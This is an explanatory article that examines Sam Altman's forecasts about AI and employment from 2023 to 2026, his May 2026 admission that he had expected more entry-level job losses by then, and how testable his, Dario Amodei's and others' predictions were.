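# Sam Altman's forecasts about AI and jobs, 2022 to 2026, and which of them failed

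## What did Altman admit in May 2026?

Sam Altman is the chief executive and a co-founder of OpenAI. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text and computer code on request. Since then, employers, politicians and journalists have asked Altman how AI will affect people's work. He has answered often, sometimes warning that many jobs would disappear and sometimes saying that people would find new ones. On 26 May 2026 he assessed his own predictions and judged the economic ones poor.

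Altman made the admission by video link, in an interview with Matt Comyn, chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, at an AI conference the bank held in Sydney. The interview lasted 45 minutes, according to Capital Brief. Comyn was a friendly questioner whose bank had a "strategic partnership" with OpenAI, announced earlier in FF News. Most of Altman's words on jobs are in two written accounts, Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026). The recording, available on Commonwealth Bank's web page *Accelerating AI*, is a better source for quotations, because the written accounts differ over whether he said he was delighted to be wrong about "this" or "that".

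### What he conceded and what he left open

Altman told Comyn that OpenAI had been "roughly right" in its predictions about the technology and "pretty wrong" about the effects on society and the economy. The second admission is too broad to show which predictions failed. He gave one example about employment, and there he switched from "we" to "I". Reuters quoted him as saying he had thought there would be "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated by now" than there had been. These are first office or professional jobs, such as junior analyst, junior programmer or assistant. He said that his intuitions on the matter "were just off" and that he now understood better why the losses had not come, mentioning that he had tried letting AI answer his email and Slack messages and disliked it.

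In these quotations, Altman conceded only that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level jobs than he had expected. He did not say that it had eliminated none, and he said nothing about call-centre staff or people in mid-career. Most importantly, the words "by now" make this an admission about timing, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. He could have made it in good faith while still expecting all of those losses by 2030. Altman said "I thought", but the bank's writer wrote that the effect was "not nearly as bad as he had once predicted". That is a slightly different claim, because an expectation he kept to himself is not a public forecast, and nobody else can check it.

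Altman explicitly left the risk open. He recalled critics saying he could have spared the world a lot of gloom, and replied that he had seen "a real risk" that people should discuss, adding, "it still may." The sentence is unfinished, but he probably meant that the harm may still come. Davies (2026) read it that way in *No AI ‘jobs apocalypse’ so far, says OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, writing that Altman had stopped short of ruling out disruption. In the same interview, Altman called the adoption of AI in the economy (how much firms and workers use it, rather than what it can do) "still very early" and warned against the "psychologically convenient" habit of pretending that the changes are all far off. If firms have barely begun to use AI, the lack of major disruption over the past three and a half years is weak evidence about the next ten.

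When Altman said in Sydney that there would be no "jobs apocalypse", the line that made the headlines, he was repeating an old objection to somebody else's forecast. His admission of error was a separate remark. He said he did not expect the kind of apocalypse that "some of the companies in our space advocate or talk about", and he named no company in the published quotations. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) set his remark against those of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, whose co-founder Chris Olah had just told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. UC San Diego's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2025), a careers article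 from that July, describes Altman and his colleague Brad Lightcap rejecting Amodei's claim because they saw little evidence for it and thought most companies too slow to change.

Reuters noted that Altman cited no jobs numbers, so it is unclear how many jobs he had expected to be eliminated by May 2026 or how many he believed had been. No published account quotes him naming an earlier forecast of his own and withdrawing it, and reporters linked his remarks to different forecasts. Axios wrote that he had been "wrong" about projections that AI would wipe out entire categories of jobs, though the quotation it printed below that claim is the one about entry-level work. Davies compared the concession with two older predictions, one about customer support and one about how quickly occupations turn over. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse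 prophecies*, called it a reversal of warnings he gave in June 2025. Any of these forecasts may deserve criticism, but it would be a mistake to cite the interview as if Altman had retracted one of them by name.

### Comyn's message the same week

Comyn, who interviewed Altman, had just published a less cheerful view in the *Australian Financial Review*. In *The AI future Australia chooses to build* (Comyn, 2026), he wrote that at his bank, as at many large organisations, "some work will be done by smaller teams". Some roles would shrink in number, others would grow, and many would keep their names while the work changed. He thought it wrong to pretend that an employer could preserve every role, and said that pretending "only ensures they are surprised later". The article was not an answer to Altman, since MPA's *CBA boss warns AI will mean smaller teams across the economy* reported on it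 before the interview.

Comyn had reason to speak carefully, because the bank had announced the year before that it would cut 45 customer service roles, then reversed the decision and conceded that its assessment had been inadequate. HCAMag's *CBA chief Matt Comyn warns against 'false reassurance' on AI job losses* describes the reversal. Comyn told the conference that he had noticed more uncertainty and anxiety among his employees, according to Morrissey's *'Surprisingly dehumanising'*, a report for the Australian news agency AAP. Another speaker, the investor Paul Bassat, was gloomier and spoke of "a lot of jobs disappearing because of efficiency", as quoted in Commonwealth Bank's own *10 big ideas shaping Australia’s AI ambitions from CommBank Accelerate AI* (2026).

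Altman and Comyn do not contradict each other. One company's teams can shrink while the economy loses no jobs, or even gains some, and Comyn also expected some roles to grow. He was describing what one large employer would do, without giving a number or a date, while Altman was describing what had not yet happened across the whole labour market. Headlines tend to drop the distinctions needed to compare such statements.

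### Tasks, jobs and what AI can do to them

A **task** is one piece of work, such as drafting a letter, and a **job** is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Altman made this distinction himself in June 2023. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are 'very good at doing tasks'* (Mollman, 2023) reported his view that the tools of the time could do tasks well but whole jobs badly, and that in the short run AI was more likely to change a person's job than to take it.

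**Exposure** is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a claims clerk at an insurer has ten tasks and AI can handle six of them, the clerk's exposure is 60%. The insurer may still keep all its clerks, either because it hasn't bought the software or because it uses the software to settle claims faster, so 60% exposure doesn't mean that 60% of clerks will lose their jobs. Exposure is of very little use for predicting job losses until one knows how employers use AI.

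**Displacement** is the loss of a job because AI does the work, including a job that an employer would otherwise have offered. This matters for young workers because a firm that stops recruiting graduates may displace a whole year's intake without dismissing anyone.

The "because" in the definition is hard to establish, as the cuts at Comyn's bank show. By late September 2026 the bank had cut more than 1,000 jobs that year, according to the Finance Sector Union's count in Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The bank replied that more than 500 of the people affected had moved into other roles there, and explained the cuts only by saying that customer needs, technology and ways of working "continue to evolve". In July the union had accused it of advertising similar jobs in India, which the bank denied. Nobody outside the bank can tell from these statements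 how many of the jobs AI displaced, and it could be most of them or hardly any. Comyn himself had complained in May that companies were grouping real automation, a weak business cycle, earlier hiring decisions, and cuts that managers make first in the hope of forcing faster change together under "AI".

The **net employment effect** of AI is the number of jobs it creates minus the number it removes, compared with what would have happened without it. If AI removes 300,000 jobs in a country and creates 250,000 others, the net effect is a loss of 50,000. Total employment may still rise that year because the population grew or interest rates fell, or it may fall for reasons unrelated to AI. A change in total employment doesn't by itself show AI's net effect, because no one can observe what employment would have been without AI.

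In May 2026, Altman conceded that he had expected too much displacement, too soon, in one group of jobs. He did not define "jobs apocalypse", but it sounds like a very large negative net effect on employment. Axios read a different claim into his words, the disappearance of a whole **job category**, meaning an entire occupation or class of jobs such as customer support. A forecaster can be wrong about any one of these and right about the rest. For example, AI could eliminate a small occupation without changing total employment, or reduce the number of beginners' jobs in fifty occupations without eliminating any of those occupations.

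### What a forecast needs before it can fail

A forecast about jobs can turn out false only if it names an event, a deadline, and a measure that will show whether the event happened. The hypothetical forecast "AI will transform junior accounting" cannot fail, because any change would count as a transformation, and if nothing has changed yet, the forecaster can say that it will. A testable version would be "By the end of 2027 the national labour force survey will count at least 20% fewer accountants under 25 than at the end of 2025", which would be false if the number fell by only 12%. The survey would measure the fall but not its cause. Attributing the fall to AI would also require a comparison, for instance with young workers in occupations that AI hardly affects.

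Amodei's forecast comes close to this standard. As Fortune (2025) reported it, he specified an event (the elimination of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs), a date (five years off, around the middle of 2030) and a measure (unemployment of 10% to 20%, when the American rate was about 4%). One weakness is that somebody must first decide which jobs count as entry-level. A larger one is that Amodei said AI *could* do this, so the forecast isn't refuted if it doesn't happen. A probability would help. A single miss doesn't prove a "70% likely" forecast wrong, but over many such forecasts one can check whether about seven in ten came true.

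Altman's statement of 26 May is harder to test. He specified an event, the elimination of entry-level white-collar jobs, and dated it after the fact with "by now". He had expected more of it than happened, but he quantified neither what he expected nor what happened, so we can't tell whether he missed by a little or by a factor of ten. He also gave no date for "It still may", so no future year could show it to be false. The Commonwealth Bank account includes no deadline for jobs, and the nearest thing to one concerned productivity. On whether companies were getting measurable gains from AI, Altman said that the technology was still very new, and that he would be "more concerned" if people were asking the same question a year later (May 2027).

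## What did Altman and OpenAI predict between ChatGPT's launch and the end of 2024?

Between February 2023 and September 2024, Altman talked about jobs in interviews, before the US Senate, on a world tour and on his blog. He usually warned that AI would remove jobs but also said that people would find new ones. He rarely said when either would happen. Several published accounts report only the warning or only the reassurance, so he seems to predict mass unemployment in some articles and to be promoting AI in others.

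### The first remarks, February and March 2023

Altman began with an optimistic forecast. On 13 February 2023, he tweeted that AI would be "the greatest force for economic empowerment" and would make a lot of people rich (Fortune, 2023). The tweet did not mention job losses.

A month later OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, and Altman gave an interview to Rebecca Jarvis of ABC News. Good Morning America's write-up, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), says he expected AI to replace some jobs in the near future. He said people had coped with great technological shifts over a couple of generations, but if some of these shifts came in "a single-digit number of years", that was "the part I worry about the most". He did not say that he expected this pace. He also said that "we find new jobs".

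ABC's write-up is milder than the interview, because it says "some" where Altman said "a lot". According to The New Atlantis, he told Jarvis that AI "is going to eliminate a lot of current jobs" and that "we can make much better ones". The phrase about the near future is also ABC's paraphrase, so holding Altman to it as a deadline would require checking the recording first.

Later that month, on Lex Fridman's podcast, Altman searched aloud for "a big category that I believe can be massively impacted" and settled on customer service. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sam Altman* (2023) dates the episode to 25 March. This was his most specific statement about employment in 2023, but he introduced the choice with "I guess", which The Hans India's *ChatGPT can massively impact customer service jobs* includes, and he gave no year. In the same conversation, Mollman reported, he supported universal basic income,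 a flat payment from the government to every person, as a "cushion" through "a dramatic transition", which suggests that he expected more than slow and minor job losses.

### What "GPTs are GPTs" measured

OpenAI's researchers were more careful than its chief executive. In March 2023, three of them and a co-author at the University of Pennsylvania published *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study of how much American work could be sped up by large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The title means that Generative Pre-trained Transformers, the models, are general-purpose technologies, like printing or the steam engine. The figures here come from the August 2023 revision.

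Raters labeled 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a database that describes 1,016 American occupations, using three main labels. A task was E1, or directly exposed, if a worker of average skill could use ChatGPT alone to finish it in half the time or less, with no difference in quality that the recipient would notice or care about. It was E2 if ChatGPT alone would not save that much time but it was "easy to imagine" software built on the model that would. All other tasks were E0. The raters had to assume that the model could handle about 2,000 words at once and had no information from the past year unless someone supplied it.

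In the paper's examples, cleaning and repairing faulty products is E0 because more than half of the task must be done by hand. Negotiating a contract is E2 because each side could write down its position for the model to reconcile, though many people would first have to accept such a tool. Software that suggests live replies to customer service agents is also an example of E2, and the agents in that example keep working but answer faster.

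People did one set of ratings and GPT-4 did another. The human raters were the researchers themselves and annotators who had reviewed the models' answers for OpenAI. They knew what the models could do but, as the researchers concede, did not come from a wide range of occupations, and they may have misjudged work they had never done. GPT-4 labelled every task in every occupation. The researchers had adjusted its instructions to bring its labels closer to a set of human ones, so the agreement between the two is less impressive than it would otherwise be. On whether ChatGPT alone was enough, people and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time. Each marked only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters labelling at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between them was a weak 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when the question was whether a task was exposed at all, with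 or without extra software.

"GPTs are GPTs" uses three formulas to turn the task labels into a score for each occupation. The lowest counts only E1 tasks. The middle one adds each E2 task as half a task, since somebody would still have to build and install the software, and the highest counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. The claims clerk has ten tasks, six of them exposed. If two of those six are E1 and four are E2, the clerk's exposure is 20%, 40% or 60%, depending on the formula.

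| Tasks that count as exposed | Share of all tasks (people / GPT-4) | Workers with at least half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| E1 only | 15% / 14% | 3% |
| E1 in full, E2 at half weight | 31% / 35% | 19% |
| E1 and E2 in full | 47% / 56% | up to 49% |

The headline figures come from the middle formula. About 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least 50%. The 19% includes occupations in which every task is E2, which score exactly 50% even though ChatGPT by itself would not halve the time needed for any of their tasks. In the last column of the table, the share of workers with at least half their tasks exposed ranges from 3% to 49% depending on the formula, and almost all of the difference comes from counting software that mostly did not exist in early 2023.

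Exposure was highest in well-paid office work. Occupations that rely on programming and writing tended to score high, while those that rely on science and critical thinking tended to score low. Interpreters, writers and public relations specialists scored near the top, and 34 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, had no exposed tasks. Among jobs that need two to four years of preparation, typically with a bachelor's degree, 34.5% of workers were in occupations that scored above half on the middle formula, compared with none among jobs that need three months or less. Because the paper scores whole occupations, a junior accountant has the same score as a partner in the firm. The paper therefore makes no forecast about entry-level workers, the group on which Altman later said his intuitions had been off.

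"GPTs are GPTs" also did not forecast job losses. It defined exposure as a stand-in for economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", so a tool that helps a translator and one that replaces her get the same score. It made no prediction about when firms would adopt the technology. A lawyer who must check every citation a model produces saves little time, and lawyers' trust in the output depends on habit, regulation and cost, which the raters did not score. According to the paper, its analysis "would largely be invalidated" if jobs do not break down into separate tasks.

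The paper does offer some support for expecting displacement, though only as a possibility and without a schedule. It describes one possible path in which AI first helps workers, then makes their jobs more precarious (writers becoming freelancers, for example), and finally automates the work. It also calls for society and policymakers to prepare for disruption.

The press and the training industry soon used the study's numbers for other purposes. In June 2024 Fortune (2024) reported that the head of Coursera, an online education company, was citing the 49% figure and crediting it to the University of Pennsylvania. The article then discussed jobs at risk and the need to retrain. Most of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI. The figure is the study's upper limit and would hold only if all the software that the raters could easily imagine were built.

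### The Senate and the world tour, May to October 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, called the effect on jobs his "biggest nightmare in the long term" and asked whether Altman shared it. Altman expected a significant impact, but said that "exactly what that impact looks like is very difficult to predict". He said GPT-4 was good at "tasks, not jobs", a distinction he repeated in India the next month. But he also said it would "entirely automate away some jobs" and create new ones that OpenAI believed would be much better. He thought that reducing the harm to workers was mostly the government's responsibility. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) is the fullest written version of his answer, but it is a rush transcript, with a note that quotations should be checked against the video.

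In the same answer, Altman said there would be "far greater jobs on the other side of this". The Decoder, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks AI will bring lots of great new jobs*, took him to mean significantly more jobs. He almost certainly meant better ones, since he immediately added that today's jobs would get better and ended on "how great the jobs of the future will be". The difference matters because jobs could get better while becoming fewer, so his remark was not necessarily a forecast of a net gain in employment.

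The most useful challenge came from another witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI industry. Marcus said new technology had always brought new professions, but that was no guarantee, and he thought this time would be different. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, though he said nobody knew whether that would take ten years or a hundred. Altman conceded more in reply than his critics usually notice. He agreed that with very powerful systems "the landscape will change", and said he was "just more optimistic" because people are creative and find new things to do with better tools. Both men expected AI to displace workers, but they disagreed about whether enough new work would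 follow. Altman's evidence that it would was the history of earlier machines, which Marcus did not accept as a guide.

At an event in India on 7 June 2023, Altman made the remark about tasks and whole jobs described above as part of a longer argument, which Mollman recorded. Altman said a programmer now managed "a team of extremely, extremely junior developers" who could each do only a one-minute task. Later the AI tools would do ten-minute tasks, and then hour-long ones. The human would still have to decide what to build and how it fitted together, though "maybe it eventually learns that, too". He gave no dates for these steps. The comparison is more alarming than he seems to have intended, because it puts AI in the junior developers' jobs and keeps the human only as their manager. He did not conclude that firms would hire fewer junior programmers, but a listener might well have.

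Altman was calm about programmers' jobs because, he argued, the world wanted so much more software than it had that tripling every developer's output would not come close to meeting the demand. This argument depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. If each programmer produces three times as much and customers want three times as much, employers need the same number of programmers. If customers want only twice as much, a third of the programmers are surplus. Altman expected demand to more than triple. That is reasonable for software, where backlogs are long, but not for every trade. Few people want three times as many tax returns, for example. He also said that some jobs would disappear, that new and better ones would appear, and that very fast change would require a new "socioeconomic contract".

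In Seoul in June 2023, Altman was asked what students should do about their careers. He told the young people in the audience that they were "about to enter the greatest golden age" and should expect the future to happen "faster than the past". *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, Ross Andersen's July 2023 profile in *The Atlantic*, reports both remarks and Altman's bluntest warning of the period: "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop."

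Just before that sentence, Altman complained that many people in AI pretend it will only ever be a supplement and will replace no one. He was correcting his own industry, and he gave no number, occupation or date. He then said that far better jobs would replace the lost ones and that "I don't think we'll want to go back". When Andersen asked what those jobs would be, Altman said he didn't know, but suggested that people would always prefer human teachers. Andersen found that hard to square with his enthusiasm for AI tutors. The profile also raises an old objection to arguments from history, that draft horses did not find new work after the car arrived. People are more adaptable than horses, but the objection does show that whether past changes worked out depends on whose outcomes are counted.

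The profile mentions one forecast with a date, though it concerns prices. Altman had said earlier that he expected the "marginal cost of intelligence", the cost of one more piece of thinking, to fall very close to zero within ten years. Andersen wrote that the earning power of a great many workers would then drop drastically. Altman had said that so much wealth would pass from labour to the owners of capital that only massive redistribution could correct it. This warning about wages could come true even if no one lost a job, so counts of lost jobs would not detect it.

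By October 2023 Altman sounded more urgent. "We are really going to have to do something about this transition," he said, in remarks that Slashdot reproduced, adding that society would have to confront the speed of the change. Earlier the same day Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm was among OpenAI's first backers, had predicted that within ten years AI would be capable of "80% of 80% of all jobs". Khosla's forecast was much more extreme than anything Altman said that year, and it should not be counted as OpenAI's.

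### From Davos to "The Intelligence Age", 2024

Altman was more reassuring at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, where he told a Bloomberg event that AI "will change jobs much less than we all think". Tangermann of the technology site Futurism contrasted the remark with other guests' predictions of dramatic job losses. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says human-level AI is coming* makes clear that he was talking about AGI, a technology far stronger than GPT-4. His forecast is impossible to test because he did not say how much "we all" thought jobs would change.

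Altman explained himself a little better on a panel at the same meeting, on 18 January. *Davos 2024* (Whiting, 2024) quotes him as saying that everyone would have more capable tools and work at "a little bit higher of a level of abstraction". People would still make decisions, he said, but more often by choosing among things the tools had produced. He gave his own job as an example, saying that he was not a great AI researcher and spent his time working out what OpenAI should do and getting people to do it. He also pointed out that chess had never been more popular, long after a computer beat the world champion, because people want to watch people. That example works for entertainers but is a poor guide to clerical jobs, because customers don't pay to watch clerks work.

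Six or seven weeks later, Marketing AI Institute's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Handle “95%” of Marketing Work* reported a much starker claim from a book by the business writers Adam Brotman and Andy Sack. They had asked Altman what AGI would mean for people who run advertising campaigns. He replied that AI would handle "95% of what marketers use agencies, strategists, and creative professionals for today", almost instantly and at almost no cost, and would probably also test the advertisements on simulated customers. When Brotman and Sack asked when AGI would arrive, he said "5 years, give or take, maybe slightly longer", adding that nobody knew exactly.

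Together, the two answers are the closest thing to a dated forecast about work in these two years. Counted from publication, the five years end in 2029 or a little later, but the interview must have taken place before the article appeared, so they may have started in 2023. The 95% refers to work that companies buy from outside agencies and creative professionals. It isn't 95% of marketing jobs and doesn't cover everything a company's own marketing staff do. Lower prices might also lead companies to order many more campaigns.

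People often leave out the condition when they repeat the quotation. In its description of Brotman and Sack's book, now called *AI First*, the publisher asks what the rapid improvement of AI means for brands "in the next five years" and then gives the 95% as Altman's answer, although he was answering a question about AGI. If AGI comes in 2040, the publisher's version will have failed in 2029, but the original forecast will not have.

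Altman's Davos remark and his 95% forecast are hard to believe together. Both are about AGI, and a technology that does nearly everything an advertising agency sells, for next to nothing, would change agency jobs about as much as people think. Altman could reconcile the two only if he assumed that the agencies' staff would soon be busy with other work, as he consistently did from the ABC interview on. In March 2024, in a second conversation with Fridman, he expected "quite capable" systems by the end of the decade and perhaps somewhat sooner, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. That fits the five years he gave Brotman and Sack.

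The next remark to cause trouble came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who spoke at Dartmouth College on 8 June 2024 (the date is from Elliott, 2024, *OpenAI's Mira Murati has it all wrong*, in the student newspaper). Some creative jobs might go away, she said, "but maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place". Elliott and others ended the quotation there. The fuller version in TechRadar's *Some creative jobs maybe will go away* adds the condition that the content those jobs produce is not of very high quality. With that condition, the remark is a judgement on poor work, whereas the short version reads as a dismissal of artists in general. It was still tactless, and Murati was still conceding that some people would lose their living to AI. PetaPixel's *OpenAI CTO* (2024) adds that she described AI as a collaborative tool that would expand human creativity.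 As a forecast, the remark is very weak because she hedged it with both "some" and "maybe".

On 23 September 2024, Altman published the essay *The Intelligence Age* on his own website (Altman, 2024). It opens by predicting that within a couple of decades people will do things that would have seemed like magic to their grandparents. His forecast about work was moderate. In a sentence quoted in Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, he expected AI to be able to change labour markets significantly, for better and worse, "in the coming years", but thought that "most jobs will change more slowly than most people think". He had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do".

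This sentence deserves more weight than the podcast remarks because Altman wrote it down and had time to revise it. His defenders should cite it, since slow change in most jobs is roughly what he reported in May 2026. But the essay also predicted very fast technical progress. It said that superintelligence, meaning AI decisively more capable than any human, was possible in "a few thousand days (!)", as quoted in Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Two thousand days from the essay's date is March 2030, and five thousand is the middle of 2038. The quoted sentences don't explain why most jobs would change slowly while AI surpassed every human. The most likely explanation is that firms and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology, as "GPTs are GPTs" had said the year before.

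### What a fair reader in December 2024 would have expected

In the table, "warning" means the speaker expected AI to remove jobs or seriously disrupt work, and "reassurance" means the speaker expected new jobs, better jobs or little change. A remark counts as dated only if the speaker gave a time by which something should happen.

| Date | Occasion | Warning or reassurance | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
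| 13 February 2023 | Tweet on economic empowerment | Reassurance | None |
| March 2023 | ABC News | Both | None; fears change within single-digit years |
| 25 March 2023 | Fridman podcast, customer service | Warning | None |
| 16 May 2023 | US Senate | Both | None |
| 7 June 2023 | Event in India | Both | None |
| July 2023 | *The Atlantic* | Both | None for jobs |
| October 2023 | "Do something about this transition" | Warning | None |
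| January 2024 | Davos | Reassurance | None |
| Published March 2024 | 95% of agency work | Warning | About five years, if AGI arrives |
| 8 June 2024 | Murati at Dartmouth | Both | None |
| 23 September 2024 | "The Intelligence Age" | Both | "In the coming years" |

By December 2024, a fair reader of these statements would have concluded that OpenAI expected AI to eliminate some jobs outright, most likely in customer service and outsourced marketing. Most other jobs would survive but change, rather slowly. New and better work would appear, though nobody at the company could say what it would be. If the change came within a few years instead of a few decades, it would hurt, and governments would have to step in, possibly with cash payments to everyone.

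The forecasts covered a long period. AGI might come around 2029 and superintelligence at some point in the 2030s, and the large effects on work were expected mostly in those years. Before then, the essay predicted "significant change" in the coming years, which could have meant two years or ten. A reader could also have objected, with some justification, that the forecasts would fit almost any outcome. They excluded a future in which AI removed no jobs and one in which people permanently ran out of work, but nearly every serious prediction about the labour market falls between those two.

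None of the statements in the table is specifically about entry-level office workers. Altman came closest in his comparison with junior developers in India, from which he drew no conclusion about hiring, and in his answer about students in Seoul, in which he promised a golden age. If he already believed in 2024 that AI would soon eliminate many first jobs, a reader could not have known it from his public remarks.

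## What did Altman warn of in the first half of 2025?

In the first half of 2025 Altman repeatedly compared AI to junior employees, as he had once done in India, but he did not say it would eliminate their jobs. The best-known forecast of that kind came from Amodei at the end of May. When two journalists put it to OpenAI's leaders four weeks later, the leaders rejected it. This makes Altman's admission of May 2026 harder to interpret, because he gave up an expectation that he had not expressed in public when the subject came up in 2025.

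### AI agents as junior colleagues

Altman's first forecast of 2025 was that the first **AI agents** might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". He made it in *Reflections*, an essay posted on his blog on 5 January, California time (Altman 2025). AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. For example, a chatbot can suggest flights for a business trip, while an agent can book one and add it to the calendar.

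Altman's forecast about AI agents has a date, but it is about what companies produce, not whom they employ. Agents could change a company's output by helping its staff do more, without anyone losing a job. The forecast is also nearly impossible to prove wrong, because Altman wrote "may" and did not explain "materially". He was much surer of the technology, writing just before the forecast that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". A year later, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport called the line about agents "a bold prediction", though the word "may" makes it more cautious than that.

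Within two days of the essay, Altman reassured listeners of *Re:Thinking*, a podcast hosted by the psychologist Adam Grant. (The episode listing, *Sam Altman on the future of AI and humanity* (ReThinking, 2025), gives the date as 7 January, and press coverage gives the 6th.) *Sam Altman says the kid he’s expecting soon will never be smarter* (Dyos, 2025) quotes him as saying, "Eventually, I think the whole economy transforms." The word "eventually" doesn't commit him to a particular decade. He accepted that some jobs go away, but added, "We always find new jobs."

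Altman also told Grant that human ability would still count, though not as "raw, intellectual horsepower". He said that working out which questions to ask would matter more than working out the answers. If he was right, that is bad news for beginners, though Altman did not say so, because junior analysts and first-year lawyers spend much of the day answering questions that senior colleagues choose. He also imagined agents that could do work that would "normally require like a whole organization over many years", which would threaten far more than first jobs. He again named no year.

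On 9 February, Altman (2025) gave his most detailed account of AI as a junior worker in *Three Observations*. He asked readers to imagine an agent that could eventually do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would have no great ideas of its own, would need a lot of supervision, and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He called it a "real-but-relatively-junior virtual coworker", then asked readers to imagine a million of them, in every field of knowledge work.

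This picture is more worrying in light of one of the three observations in the title, Altman's claim that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Suppose that an agent able to do a junior programmer's work costs $100,000 a year, about as much as the programmer. At that rate it would cost $10,000 a year later and $1,000 the year after, and an employer would need a good reason to hire the programmer. There are such reasons, since somebody has to supervise the agents and a firm that never hires juniors will eventually run out of seniors. Altman discussed neither the danger to beginners nor the reasons it might not happen.

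Altman told readers that "the world will not change all at once; it never does", and that people in 2025 would "mostly spend their time in the same way they did in 2024". This was the plainest forecast he made in these six months about ordinary life in a specific year. In the longer run, he expected AGI to affect industries unevenly, with some changing very little, and thought that people's future occupations "may not look very much like the jobs of today".

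Altman's one real warning in the essay was that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and that fixing it might require early intervention. He was open to remedies such as a "compute budget", an allowance that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. As in 2023, the warning was about who gets the money, not about lost jobs.

On 2 June Altman returned to the comparison in San Francisco, at the annual conference of the data company Snowflake. Techusiness, which posted the conversation online, gives the date. According to a live blog by TechRadar (2025), he likened the AI of the day to an intern, a junior employee at best, and expected it to become more like an experienced one. The phrase "a junior employee at best" is the reporter's, not Altman's. Telecomlive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI can help ‘discover new knowledge’* quotes him describing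 people who say that their job now is "to assign work to a bunch of agents", check its quality and work out how it fits together. He had described programmers in much the same way in India two years before.

A forecast of lost entry-level jobs also assumes that firms will adopt agents quickly and use them instead of recruits. Altman stated neither assumption in *Reflections*, *Three Observations*, or the published extracts from *Re:Thinking* and the Snowflake conference.

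### Amodei's forecast of May 2025

Amodei made both assumptions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported on 28 May his forecast that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% "in the next one to five years". Accounts that mention only "five years" omit the start of that range, which ran from May 2026 to May 2030. It began in the same week as Altman's interview with Comyn.

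Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment meant a rise of 6 to 16 percentage points from the American rate of about 4%. In a labour force of about 170 million, that is roughly 10 to 27 million more people out of work. The reporters paraphrased this forecast rather than quoting it. In his closest direct quotation, Amodei describes a world in which "cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year", the budget balances and "20% of people don't have jobs". The reporters called this one very possible scenario, which is weaker than a prediction.

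According to Axios, business leaders would notice the savings from AI almost overnight. They would stop opening new jobs, then stop filling the ones that people left, and only then replace existing workers with agents. The first two steps would hurt first-time job seekers before anyone else. Amodei expected companies to move, in "as little as a couple of years or less", from using AI to help workers towards using it to do the work. Fortune (2026) reported that his framing has since shifted considerably.

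The reporters presented Altman as the optimist. Under the label "The other side", they wrote that he made the case for "realistic optimism" and quoted his September 2024 essay. They also wrote that Amodei was saying on the record what other leading AI executives had told them privately. They did not name those executives, so this isn't evidence about Altman in particular, but it suggests that in 2025 the heads of AI companies did not always say in public what they feared about jobs.

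### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman published his own warning, *The Gentle Singularity*, two weeks later, on 10 June. He argued that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that living through the change would feel manageable. (The "singularity" is an imagined point at which technical progress becomes too fast for people to follow.) Jobs come up more than halfway through. "There will be very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away," he wrote, and immediately added that the world would be getting richer so quickly that governments could seriously consider policies that had never been possible before.

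The warning is firmer than most of his earlier ones because he wrote "will" and not "may". But it takes up only half a sentence, surrounded by three paragraphs of reassurance. He wrote that people would "figure out new things to do and new things to want", as they had after the industrial revolution. He also thought they would keep one lasting advantage over AI, which is that people care about other people and not much about machines. He added that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, and he hoped that people today would think the same of jobs a thousand years from now.

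The industrial revolution is a poor precedent for a quick adjustment, since it took generations and many displaced workers did not live to see the benefits. Altman needed an example of people finding new work within a few years. His other argument, that a richer world could afford to compensate the losers, is better, but it depends on governments choosing to do so.

Altman wrote that agents that could do "real cognitive work" had arrived in 2025, that systems that could "figure out novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. But he didn't say which classes of jobs would disappear, or when. Most of the text around the line about jobs is about the 2030s, and he ends the same paragraph by looking back "in a few decades" on gradual changes that had added up to something big. He probably meant that the losses would be spread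 over many years, most of them after 2026.

The line does not mention entry-level work either. It is about whole occupations disappearing rather than occupations losing only their entry-level jobs.

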